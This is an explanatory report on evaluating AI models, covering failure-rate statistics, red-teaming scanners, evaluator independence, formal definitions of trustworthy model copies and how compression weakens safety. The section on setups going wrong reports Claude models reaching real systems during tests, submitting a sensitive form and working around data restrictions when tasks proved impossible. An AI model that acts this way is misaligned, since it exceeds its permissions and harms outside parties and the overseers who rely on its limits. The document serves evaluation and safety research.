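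The fairness test needs a baseline, because a chatbot's replies vary even when the question stays the same. Suppose the chatbot recommends a different loan in 6% of the pairs with different names. If it also does so in 5% of pairs with identical names, changing the name accounts for only about 1 percentage point.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that agents are harder to test than chatbots because they take many steps, change their surroundings and adapt to what they find. An agent that misreads one file may do everything afterwards correctly and still get the wrong answer. Evaluators can distinguish this agent from one that misunderstood the whole task by reading the log, but not from a score for the final answer.

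Testers can use ready-made versions of more than 200 evaluations from Inspect Evals, a shared collection. Most of them need 0.5 GB of free memory, according to the package page for *inspect-evals 0.22.0*, but some that use sandboxes need up to 32 GB. The collection also makes results easier to compare, because two teams that run the same version send the same questions and grade the answers the same way. Both teams should state the version, since a change in grading can alter a score, as it did in COMPL-AI.

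### How certain is a 10% failure rate?

Suppose the agent opens the staff folder in 20 of the 200 samples, a failure rate of 10%. Inspect can report a standard error with the rate. For independent samples, it is about:

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 200) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

The true rate is probably within two standard errors of the measured one, so between about 6% and 14%.

The bank then tests a second model, which opens the folder in 12 samples, or 6%. The difference of 4 points has its own standard error, which is larger because both rates are uncertain:

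√(0.1 × 0.9 / 200 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 200) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points

If the two models had the same true failure rate, a gap of at least 4 points would still appear about one time in seven. The bank therefore can't conclude from the totals that the second model is safer. It would need about 720 samples per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true failure rates of 10% and 6%.

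The bank can learn more, and more easily, by using the log to find the samples that only one model failed, since both models worked on the same 200. If the second model's 12 failures are all among the first model's 20, the models differ on 8 samples, and the second model did better on all 8. Eight coin tosses all land the same way less than 1% of the time, so this is good evidence of a real difference. If the models share only 4 failures, they differ on 24 samples. The second model did better on 16 of these and worse on 8, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance about 15% of the time.

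Running each sample five times produces 1,000 results, but the extra runs may add little information. If the first model fails on the same 20 samples every time, the standard error is still 2.1 points, because the bank has learned nothing more about how the model handles other customers. If every sample instead has a 10% chance of failure on each run, the standard error falls to just under 1 point. Inspect averages the runs of each sample before it calculates the standard error, so it does not treat 1,000 results as 1,000 separate samples.

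### Scanning for known weaknesses

A vulnerability scanner such as Garak searches a model for many known weaknesses without requiring the user to write a dataset. Each of its probes sends the model inputs designed to reveal one kind of failure, and its detectors check the outputs for signs of that failure. PyRIT and Giskard look for similar weaknesses, PyRIT with scripted tests that can run over several turns of a conversation and Giskard with a library of tests. These tools can find only the kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of, and a detector may miss a failure that takes an unexpected form.

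*The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (Agent Security Index, 2026) compares 16 red teaming tools, including Inspect. Garak belongs to the chip maker NVIDIA and PyRIT to Microsoft, and Giskard also sells a commercial platform. Promptfoo has more stars on the code-sharing site GitHub than any other open-source tool on the list. It is now part of OpenAI, which develops the kind of language models that Promptfoo tests. Promptfoo's code is still open, so outsiders can check it for favouritism, but OpenAI can decide which new tests its staff write first.

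### What makes a result sound

The standard error measures only sampling variation, not whether the bank tested the right thing. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) warns that a safety claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it". It divides its recommendations into designing, running and reporting an evaluation.

Designing a test starts with deciding what the model should do. Anthropic wants a safety evaluation to measure whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be, even when the person asking means no harm, as with a question about the right dose of a drug. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers seeking grants to define exactly what counts as a pass or a fail and to measure both harmful answers and excessive refusals. The bank, for example, should decide before it sees the results whether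 listing the names of the staff files counts as opening the folder. Otherwise, it may choose the definition that makes its preferred model look better.

The bank should first confirm that the agent can complete each task in the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) observes that agents often look for other routes when a task is impossible, which makes them more likely to go beyond what the tester intended. For comparisons between models, OpenAI advises testers to keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and to choose the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) in advance. If one model gets 30 messages and another gets 100, the second may do better only because of its larger budget.

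A report should include these settings, along with the cost and known limitations. The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends giving readers enough information to understand and trust the results. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading an evaluation like any other experiment, by asking what it measured and which claims that supports. The bank measured how often an agent opened one forbidden folder while working on invented customers. It can report that rate, but the result doesn't support a claim that the agent protects confidential data in general.

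### When the setup goes wrong

A sandbox protects outside systems only if it is isolated from them. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Another organisation's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told they had no internet access. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic blames both the models, which took harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow goal, and the setup, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real.

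Anthropic now asks outside testers to check the sandbox's isolation before every evaluation and to use a live monitor that ends any run that goes out of bounds. It also wants boundaries written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of statements about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction still applies if the sandbox turns out to be open and the statement is therefore false.

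Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less severe cases in which Claude acted on real websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. For example, it submitted a sensitive form that it should not have and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic found that the cases identified so far had minimal impact.

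Most of these cases happened when Claude couldn't finish a task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026). The tasks were ordinary, such as searching the web and filling in forms. Anthropic thinks it could probably have avoided some of the failures by clearly stating the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. It switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring.

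Clearer instructions would make such tests safer but could hide the problem. Anthropic acknowledges that people give models ambiguous tasks every day, so testers would learn little from clear tasks alone about how the model behaves in use. Testers can keep the ambiguous tasks and replace the real website with a simulated one inside the sandbox.

A faulty setup can also distort the measurement. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in all 12 runs. However, a setup error had given the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. Twelve successes in 12 runs would be strong evidence of a success rate above about 78%, because a model with a lower rate would manage it less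 than 5% of the time, but this applies only to a network with the same error. More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the head start.

The institute also deliberately switched off the model's cyber safeguards and ran the simulation without a security team. The result therefore reflects the model's capabilities, and Thesis9 notes that it doesn't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. It is still a large advance over the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in every attempt. The comparison is fair if both models had the same head start, though neither result shows what would happen without the error.

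### The dispute over outside evaluators

A developer that tests its own models has an interest in good results, so several companies have invited outside evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

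Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that this is not enough. He examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR, and found many links between its members, AI companies and charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of one member organisation, Guidelight, had worked for OpenAI and for a charity in the movement. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for such ties.

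These links are not evidence that any evaluator softened a finding, and Bak-Coleman says his argument is about the structure, not individuals' intentions. He applies METR's own standard, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust an assessment materially less. He doubts that the public would accept a similar arrangement between oil companies and their inspectors. However, many people who know how to test the most advanced models learned how at the companies that build them, so a strict ban on past employment could exclude much of the expertise evaluators need.

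An evaluator's independence matters less when outsiders can repeat the test. If an evaluator publishes its Inspect task and logs, a critic can rerun the task and read the transcripts, whoever paid for the work. Evaluators inside a company often can't publish that much. Anthropic says it cannot share all the relevant information because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Readers then have to rely on the evaluator's judgement, so its funding and staff matter more.

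Even an independent evaluator may lack a good test. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) says that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control.

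Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' specific safety claims. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, warns that this work may achieve little if evaluators lack access, resources or influence over decisions. Cotra objects that companies do not yet make claims precise enough to check. The bank could claim that its agent opens a forbidden folder in fewer than 5% of runs, and anyone with the task and the model could test that. Nobody has yet agreed on a dataset and a scorer for testing the claim that a model will never try to escape human control.

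## A formal definition of a trustworthy copy

A bank that retrains a model it has already tested can either rerun every test or compare the new model's outputs with the old one's and keep the old test results if the outputs are similar enough. The second option saves work, but the bank must first define "similar enough". Ceragioli and Primiero (2025) offer four definitions in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*. The strictest requires identical probabilities, and the loosest requires only that the copy never underestimates the outcomes that matter.

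The two logicians work at the University of Milan, where BRIO also began. They write their definitions in a calculus, a set of symbols with rules for deriving one statement from others. They call it Typed Natural Deduction for Probabilistic Queries, or TNDPQ.

### Statements about a model's predictions

The basic statement in TNDPQ is a judgment. It gives the probability that a trained model assigns to an outcome for a person who fits a description:

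Age: 27, Gender: female, Marital status: married or divorced, Ethnicity: not white ▷ Loan: yes_0.60

The description stands to the left of the triangle and the prediction to the right. This model gives such a woman a 60% chance of getting a loan. To compare two models, the notation also has to show where the prediction came from:

Γ ⊢ A_σ(a) : α_f

Γ is the training data, A is the learning algorithm, and σ is the description of the person. The model predicts the target a, such as the loan decision; α is one possible value of a, and f is the probability of that value.

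The calculus uses ordinary rules of probability. If half the people who fit the rest of the description are women, the probability that such a person is a woman who gets a loan is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. The rules can also be used to find a subgroup's probability from the whole group's. Suppose 45% of the women are married and 10% are divorced, and the model gives the divorced women a 40% chance. The married women's chance must then be (0.60 × 0.55 − 0.40 × 0.10) / 0.45, or about 64%, which is 24 percentage points higher than the divorced women's, a difference not visible in the single figure of 60%.

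### Changing the algorithm or the data

In TNDPQ, a copy differs from its original in either the learning algorithm or the training data. Ceragioli and Primiero imagine a lender with a credit model, M1. The lender trains M2 on the same historical data with different settings, and M3 with the original algorithm on a local branch's data. Each copy differs from M1 in only one component, so any difference in its predictions has one possible source.

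Agreement between original and copy can help explain why a model behaves well. If a fair credit model makes the same predictions after the lender replaces its algorithm, this suggests that the fairness comes from the training data rather than from a safeguard in the algorithm, unless both algorithms contain the same safeguard. If the predictions stay the same when the data change, either the algorithm is good at ignoring misleading patterns or the two data sets have similar underlying patterns. The researchers recommend trying several data sets to rule out coincidence.

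A quantized model is not strictly a copy in this sense, because it has the same algorithm and training data as the original and differs only in its weights. But the four definitions compare only predictions, so a tester can apply them to a quantized model too.

### The four relations

Let f_i be the probability the original assigns to value i of the target, and g_i the probability the copy assigns to it. The user chooses which values are relevant.

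| The copy is | if |
|---|---|
| justifiably trustworthy | g_i = f_i for every value |
| equally trustworthy | g_i = f_i for every relevant value |
| weakly trustworthy | g_i ≥ f_i for every relevant value, and both models give probability 0 to the same values |
| almost trustworthy | g_i ≥ f_i for every relevant value |

Ceragioli and Primiero illustrate the relations with an example: software that estimates how severe a patient's hepatitis is. A doctor who wants to catch serious cases might treat moderate, major and extreme hepatitis as the relevant values. The table gives invented probabilities for one patient.

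| | Absent | Minor | Moderate | Major | Extreme | Relation to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | |
| Copy A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | equally trustworthy |
| Copy B | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 | weakly trustworthy |
| Copy C | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.08 | only almost trustworthy |

Copy A matches the original on all three relevant values. It halves the probability of a minor case, but the doctor has decided that this doesn't matter. Copy B raises all three relevant probabilities and still allows for all five diagnoses. It is acceptable as a precaution, since a false alarm may lead only to another blood test while a missed case could be dangerous. Copy C also errs on the side of caution, but it can never diagnose minor hepatitis because it has moved the minor cases into the more serious categories.

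These verdicts concern one patient. A copy is almost trustworthy for a whole test set only if it meets the condition for every patient in it. It fails if it gives even one of 1,000 patients a 4% probability of extreme hepatitis where the original gave 5%. An average over all the patients would probably hide that case.

### Which relations imply which

A justifiably trustworthy copy meets all the other definitions, and every equally or weakly trustworthy copy is also almost trustworthy. Copy A is both equally and weakly trustworthy, but neither property implies the other. Copy B is weakly but not equally trustworthy. A copy with probabilities of 0.70, 0, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 would be equally but not weakly trustworthy, because it matches the relevant values but drops the minor cases.

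The looser relations allow a copy to differ from the original only because the user doesn't declare every value relevant. Suppose the doctor declared all five diagnoses relevant and accepted any copy that made each at least as probable as before. The probabilities must add up to 1, so if extreme hepatitis rises from 0.05 to 0.07, the others must fall by 0.02 in total. The doctor doesn't accept a fall in any of them, so the copy has to match the original exactly.

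The same arithmetic applies to equal trustworthiness. If a copy of a loan model with two outcomes, repayment and default, matches the original on default, it must also match on repayment. Equal trustworthiness therefore differs from exact agreement only when the user leaves out at least two values, such as absent and minor hepatitis.

### Copies of copies

A hospital may retrain a diagnostic model repeatedly for years, each time starting from the latest version. All four relations are transitive, so if B is almost trustworthy with respect to A, and C with respect to B, then C is almost trustworthy with respect to A. The guarantee covers only the values that were relevant at both steps. If the hospital checked moderate, major and extreme cases the first time but only major and extreme cases the second, the guarantee doesn't cover how C treats moderate cases.

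Two copies of the same original can disagree with each other. Ceragioli and Primiero consider two identical systems that give some probability to a value outside the relevant set. They prove that these systems can start two infinite sequences of copies in which each copy is almost trustworthy with respect to the one before, yet the two sequences never again give identical probabilities.

The proof moves probability from an irrelevant value to a relevant one, at a different rate in each line of copies. Suppose two hospitals, North and South, start with the hepatitis model above. Each new copy at North moves half of the remaining probability of "absent" to "moderate", while each new copy at South moves a third. The other three probabilities stay the same.

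| Copy | North: absent | North: moderate | South: absent | South: moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.500 | 0.150 | 0.500 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.525 | 0.222 | 0.428 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.588 | 0.148 | 0.502 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.641 |

Every copy in the table is weakly trustworthy, because the probability of "absent" never reaches zero. A similar construction works for equally trustworthy copies, which can shift probability back and forth between "absent" and "minor" forever and would always agree on the relevant values.

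The theorem shows only that such lines exist, not that copying usually produces them. In this example, the hospitals also end up less than 1 percentage point apart by the tenth copy. The bigger problem is how far both have moved from the original, which gave the patient an even chance of not having hepatitis. North's tenth copy puts that chance at 1 in 2,000, and the hospital could have approved every step.

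### Questions that combine several predictions

Doctors may also want to know the probability of a combination, such as a patient having both severe chickenpox and severe hepatitis. If the two diseases are independent, exact agreement on each disease implies exact agreement on any combination of them. Likewise, equal trustworthiness on the relevant individual values implies equal trustworthiness on their combinations.

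Weak and almost trustworthiness are preserved under "and" and "or", but not under "not". Suppose the original gives a patient a 10% probability of severe chickenpox and a 5% probability of extreme hepatitis. The probability of severe chickenpox without extreme hepatitis is then 0.10 × 0.95, or 9.5%. A copy that raises extreme hepatitis to 20% and leaves chickenpox unchanged is almost trustworthy on both diseases, but it lowers the combined probability to 8%. If a hospital uses that figure to choose patients for a treatment that is unsafe with extreme hepatitis, it is relying on an underestimate, even though the copy underestimates neither disease.

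A copy can also agree with the original on the probability of a combination of outcomes without agreeing on each outcome. For example, it could raise the total probability of moderate, major and extreme hepatitis from 30% to 35% while lowering the probability of extreme hepatitis from 5% to 1%, and a hospital that compared only the totals would miss the drop.

However, comparing each value separately can reject a copy for being too cautious. A copy that gives 0.50, 0.20, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 has moved 10 percentage points from "moderate" to "extreme". It fails because "moderate" has gone down, and the relations treat the five diagnoses as unordered labels. TNDPQ lets the user get round this by defining combined values as relevant. If the doctor chooses "moderate or worse", "major or worse" and "extreme", the original gives 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and the copy gives 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15, so the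 copy passes.

### Exact, inexact and approximate copies

The idea of grading copies comes from earlier work on ordinary software. Angius and Primiero, in *The Logic of Identity and Copy for Computational Artefacts*, compare programs by their behaviour, meaning the steps they take from one state to another. With an exact copy, each program can match every step of the other, a relation called bisimulation. With an inexact copy, the match holds in only one direction. An approximate copy shares some behaviour with the original, but each may do things that the other cannot.

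Suppose a cash machine's program can pay out money after checking the customer's PIN and can display the balance. An inexact copy might do both and also pay out small sums without a PIN. An approximate copy might pay out money after checking the PIN and sell phone credit, but not display the balance. An approximate copy of an approximate copy may not be an approximate copy of the original. For example, a program that only sells phone credit shares some behaviour with the approximate copy but none with the original.

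In *Copying safety and liveness properties of computational artefacts*, Angius and Primiero examine whether copies preserve two kinds of guarantee. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a payment without a PIN. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the customer getting the card back. They show that only exact copies are certain to preserve both. For other copies, they provide two algorithms that check whether a particular copy does so.

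Testing the copy can sometimes also reveal something about the original. Ceragioli and Primiero report from this earlier work that if an inexact copy satisfies such a property, the original does too. This makes sense for the cash machine because the copy can do everything the original can, so if the copy never pays out without a PIN, the original never does either.

In *Bias and Miscomputation*, Manganini (2025) writes that the one-way relation holds when a model displays only behaviours of the system it represents. Such a copy does no more than its original, so it could not introduce a new way to pay out money without a PIN. Because the relation runs one way, anyone who relies on a guarantee for an inexact copy needs to check whether the copy or the original can do more.

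### Matching probabilities instead of steps

These relations don't fit machine learning models well, because the models' outputs are probabilistic and their inner workings are hard to observe. *Defining Formal Validity Criteria for Machine Learning Models* (Manganini and Primiero, 2026) therefore proposes weaker, probabilistic versions, which compare a model with the part of the world it is meant to represent rather than with another model.

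The strictest version Manganini describes requires the model's probabilities to match those in the world, which only a perfect classifier could achieve. The next requires the model to give every outcome it predicts at least the probability that outcome has in the world. The loosest requires only some of the model's behaviours to match and allows others that have no counterpart in the world. Manganini links this version to overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training data, and leaves the full formal treatment for later.

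Ceragioli and Primiero present their own relations as the forms of trust that correspond to such weaker matches, but a copy can satisfy a definition in one set and fail its counterpart in the other. Suppose the original hepatitis model described the world perfectly. Copy C would satisfy Manganini's middle version, because each of the four diagnoses it still uses is at least as probable as in the original. Copy B would not, because the probability of "absent" has fallen from 0.50 to 0.45. However, copy B is weakly trustworthy and copy C is not. The results differ because Manganini's version allows a model to drop an outcome, whereas weak trustworthiness forbids this but allows other falls in the values that the user considers irrelevant.

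### What a trustworthy copy can still get wrong

All four relations assume that the original is trustworthy. In Ceragioli and Primiero's lending example, M1 is accurate but discriminates against some subgroups by ethnicity and marital status. A copy that reproduced all of M1's probabilities would qualify as justifiably trustworthy even though it would discriminate just as much, while one that corrected the discrimination would not qualify. "Faithful" would be a more accurate name for what the relations measure. A lender needs separate evidence, such as a fairness test, that the original is trustworthy.

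The looser relations also don't guarantee that a copy of a fair model will be fair. Suppose two loan applicants differ only in sex, and the original gives each a 10% probability of default. The copy gives the man 10% and the woman 30%. If default is the relevant value, the copy is weakly trustworthy for both applicants, because it doesn't underestimate the risk of either. But a bank that uses the copy and rejects anyone above 20% would lend to the man and refuse the woman. The researchers acknowledge that preserving a specific ethical property may take special precautions, and that a model can be fair on each of two attributes but unfair to people with a particular combination of the two.

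The definitions also set no upper limit on overestimation. The copies in the researchers' examples overestimate serious hepatitis "lightly", but they don't have to. A copy that gave our patient probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.38 would be weakly trustworthy, although it puts the chance of at least moderate disease at 98% instead of 30%. Doctors would soon learn to ignore it, or would treat many people who weren't ill.

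Ceragioli and Primiero point out that a user who wants to prevent an increase can select the opposite set of values as relevant. This works with two outcomes, but with five it limits only the total probability of the unselected ones. If the doctor selects "absent" and "minor", the copy with probabilities 0.50, 0.20, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 passes even though it triples the probability of extreme hepatitis. The doctor can't impose both requirements, because together they would force all five probabilities to match the original's.

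A simple repair would be to add a tolerance t:

f_i ≤ g_i ≤ f_i + t, for every relevant value i

With t = 0.05, copy B would pass, but copy C would fail because it raises "moderate" by 0.10. However, a copy that passes when compared with the previous copy could still fail when compared with the original. Five successive copies could each add 0.05, leaving the fifth 0.25 above the original. A hospital that used a tolerance would therefore have to keep the original model and compare every new version with it.

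### Exact probabilities and finite tests

The definitions also require more precision than a test can provide. A tester can read the probability for a given patient directly from many classifiers, but two separately trained models will rarely agree exactly. A copy that gives 0.1499 where the original gave 0.15 doesn't meet even the definition of almost trustworthy.

Other systems return only an answer, so the tester has to estimate the probabilities by running them many times. Suppose the original and a perfect copy each diagnose the same patient 1,000 times. Each should report moderate hepatitis about 150 times, but the standard error is 11, so the two counts will usually differ. The copy's counts would be at least as high as the original's on all three relevant values only about 11% of the time, so even the loosest of the four relations, applied directly to the counts, would usually reject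 a perfect copy. Statistical tests of equality avoid this by rejecting a copy only when the difference is larger than chance would explain.

No number of runs without a diagnosis of minor hepatitis can show that its probability is exactly zero. The difference between zero and a tiny probability can also be trivial. If copy C gave "minor" a probability of 0.001 and "moderate" 0.249, it would become weakly trustworthy but no more useful to a doctor. Most neural network classifiers give every category some probability, however small, so for them being weakly trustworthy and being almost trustworthy are equivalent.

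More data would narrow these uncertainties but not remove them. Glukhov argues in *Position* that finite data cannot determine whether two trained systems behave identically. Inspecting their internals doesn't settle the question either, because modern models can compute the same function in structurally different ways. Glukhov concludes that people who treat a trained model as a stable object rely on some standard of equivalence that they rarely state. The four relations at least make the standard explicit and require the user to specify which outcomes matter.

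Ceragioli and Primiero support their definitions with proofs and invented examples rather than experiments on real models. They plan to add a module for checking copies to the MIRAI Toolbox, a platform for evaluating machine learning systems. BRIO implements an earlier calculus from the same research group that allows for a threshold. The module for copies would need a threshold too, because without one it would reject almost every copy it tested.

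## Compressed and distilled copies: what is lost when accuracy is kept

Developers who compress language models have usually relied on a simpler check than the four trust relations. They run the original and the copy on the same benchmarks and accept the copy if its accuracy is about the same. But if 5% of the answers turn from right to wrong and another 5% turn from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though the result has changed on one question in ten.

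Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call these changes flips:

flip rate = (answers that went from right to wrong + answers that went from wrong to right) / all answers

The bank's quantized credit model from the first section corrected 15 mistakes and introduced 15 new ones in 1,000 decisions, so its flip rate is 3%. A change from one wrong answer to another doesn't count as a flip.

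Researchers at Microsoft applied six quantization schemes to chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families. Across seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by no more than about 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between correct and incorrect. Only the scheme that stored weights at 8 bits and did the rest of the calculation at 16 caused almost no flips. When the researchers pruned a Llama 2 model, deleting more of its weights barely changed its accuracy but steadily raised its flip rate.

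The gains and losses nearly cancel out because models are less sure of their wrong answers, so rounding errors overturn these more easily. This helps offset the losses, since on a question with four options, a right answer that changes always becomes wrong, while a wrong answer that changes at random has only a one in three chance of becoming right. In the largest Llama 2 model, the average gap in probability between the top two options was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Quantizing it to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. If it had answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, it would lose 30 right answers and change 53 wrong ones, about 18 of which would become right. Accuracy would fall by only 1.2 points, but 48 answers would switch between right and wrong.

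Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that flips are only a warning, and that accuracy may be enough if the copy will be used for tasks much like the benchmark. They also tested free conversation, with GPT-4 as the judge. The largest Llama 2 model scored 7.43 out of 10 and its 4-bit copy scored 7.02. A smaller Llama 2 model scored higher after the same compression, which the researchers attributed to noise in the judging.

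Which answers flip also matters for safety and fairness. A chatbot that stops helping with a lottery scam but starts giving weapon instructions has become less safe, even if it gives the same number of harmful answers.

### Measuring smaller shifts

A copy can also move close to a different answer without flipping. To detect this, a tester compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). One measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and another is total variation distance, both of which BRIO offers for credit decisions:

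total variation = ½ · Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

Suppose the original model gives "approve" a probability of 50%, "reject" 40% and "refer" 10%, and the copy gives them 45%, 46% and 9%. The total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities, is 0.06, and the most likely word has changed from "approve" to "reject".

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models with their originals. It counted a flip whenever the most likely next token changed, whether or not there was a right answer. The flip rate was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05, so a total variation of 0.06 means roughly 6% of choices change.

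The Kullback-Leibler divergence is harder to interpret. For small shifts, it grows with the square of the shift, and its relation to the share of flipped choices depends on the model and the text. By Felicio's estimates, a divergence of 0.01 could mean that 1.3% to 5.7% of choices had flipped. Compression reports usually give this divergence, but a lower figure in one report than in another doesn't prove that the copy is more faithful.

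### The first broad test of compressed models

Neither measure shows whether a copy has become less safe or less fair. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad test of this. It covered three 13-billion-weight models: Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna. The compression methods were two kinds of quantization, GPTQ and AWQ, and three pruning methods that delete two of every four neighbouring weights.

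The study scored the models from 0 to 100 on stereotypes, toxicity, privacy, fairness, ethics and three kinds of robustness: to adversarial inputs, to unfamiliar inputs and to misleading examples in the prompt. A general knowledge exam measured ordinary performance.

The 8-bit copies lost less than 3 points on every measure. For lower precisions, the researchers focused on the Llama 2 chat model. Its 4-bit copies lost less than 5 points on every dimension and improved on some. With GPTQ, the ethics score rose from 54.1 to 76.3. At 3 bits, GPTQ lowered the exam score by about 8 points and the toxicity score by about 50. That copy did not follow an instruction to avoid toxic content, and it responded to 80% of the toxicity prompts, compared with 10% to 60% for the higher-precision versions. Pruning caused losses of more than 5 points on at least three dimensions.

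The 8-bit copy appeared fairer in one test because it refused to answer more than half of the questions, about men and women alike. Scores depended on the random sample of text that the software used to decide how to round the weights. With different samples, the 4-bit GPTQ copies varied by more than 5 points in fairness and ethics, so a good result for one copy doesn't show that another made with the same method will do as well.

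### Which findings have held

Later studies support the conclusion that ordinary performance can hide a loss of trustworthiness, but they are less reassuring about 4-bit and 8-bit copies. In *UNICOMP*, last revised in August 2026, von Rad, Cao and Geiger tested pruning, quantization and distillation on more than 40 data sets, 30 of which cover safety, fairness, robustness and other aspects of reliability. The table gives some of their results as percentages of the original model's score.

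| Original | Copy | Knowledge | Safety | Fairness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AWQ, 4 bits | 100 | 98 | 68 | 99 |
| | GPTQ, 4 bits | 100 | 84 | 77 | 97 |
| | SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 97 | 102 | 70 | 98 |
| | Wanda, half the weights pruned | 84 | 101 | 85 | 84 |
| | Minitron-Width, distilled | 95 | 84 | 75 | 79 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | AWQ, 4 bits | 99 | 93 | 103 | 102 |
| | GPTQ, 4 bits | 99 | 87 | 72 | 103 |
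| | SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 100 | 96 | 67 | 104 |
| | Wanda, half the weights pruned | 90 | 77 | 58 | 97 |
| | Low-Rank Clone, distilled | 92 | 72 | 124 | 102 |

The 4-bit GPTQ copy of Llama kept nearly all of its knowledge but lost 16% of its safety score and 23% of its fairness score. Across 17 pairs of method and model, the rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04, so neither helped predict the other. The correlations for fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) were not significant. With so few pairs, a correlation must be about 0.5 or more to be significant, so a weak link is still possible. Copies that retained more performance did tend to retain more robustness, with a correlation of 0.86.

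Quantization still looks safer than pruning on most measures, but not all. The pruned Llama copy kept its full safety score, while its reasoning score fell to 40% of the original's. Pruning can also be unpredictable. In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026), one pruning method cut Gemma 1.1 7B's fairness score from 44.7% to 24.4%, while another raised it to 54.5%.

Researchers disagree about which dimension suffers most from quantization. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports a larger and more consistent decline in safety than in fairness, and more instability in languages other than English. Von Rad and colleagues found that fairness fell further than safety in five of the six quantized copies. A tester therefore can't check one dimension and assume the others are fine. In the critical-weight study, keeping the weights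 that matter most for safety and fairness at their original precision reduced the losses, so a developer who finds a problem may not have to give up quantization.

Averages can also hide losses within a dimension. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites research in which quantization changed overall bias scores by less than 2%, but its effects on demographic groups differed by up to 18.6%.

A copy can have weaknesses that the original lacks. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found strings of text that had no effect on the full Qwen3-4B model but made its quantized copies comply with harmful requests. A tester who tried only attacks that worked on the original would miss these strings.

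Most of this newer evidence comes from open models with 8 billion weights or fewer. The losses may be smaller in larger models, since Dutta and colleagues generally found fewer flips in them, but even the 70-billion-weight model they tested had flip rates of 3% to 8% at 4 bits.

### Learning from a safe teacher

Distillation can make a student model easier to jailbreak even when it learns from the answers of a safer teacher. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make models safer by fine-tuning them (training them further on new examples) on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, on which jailbreaks succeeded 3.1% of the time. Jailbreak success rates rose after the students were trained on these answers, from 5.0% to 19.7% for Gemma 2 2B and from 5.7% to 8.6% for Qwen3-8B. Repeated training runs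 gave similar results, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trained student models on the reasoning of several teacher models and found that the gap in safety between teacher and student was not proportional to the teacher's size or ability. Using a more capable teacher therefore does not necessarily narrow the gap.

Developers also fine-tune models to reason more briefly, which makes them cheaper to run. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) reports that this usually makes a model worse on at least one dimension of trustworthiness, and which one depends on the model and the method. The loss is avoidable, since one version of Qwen3-8B stayed close to the original on all three dimensions tested.

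### When the scoring creates the difference

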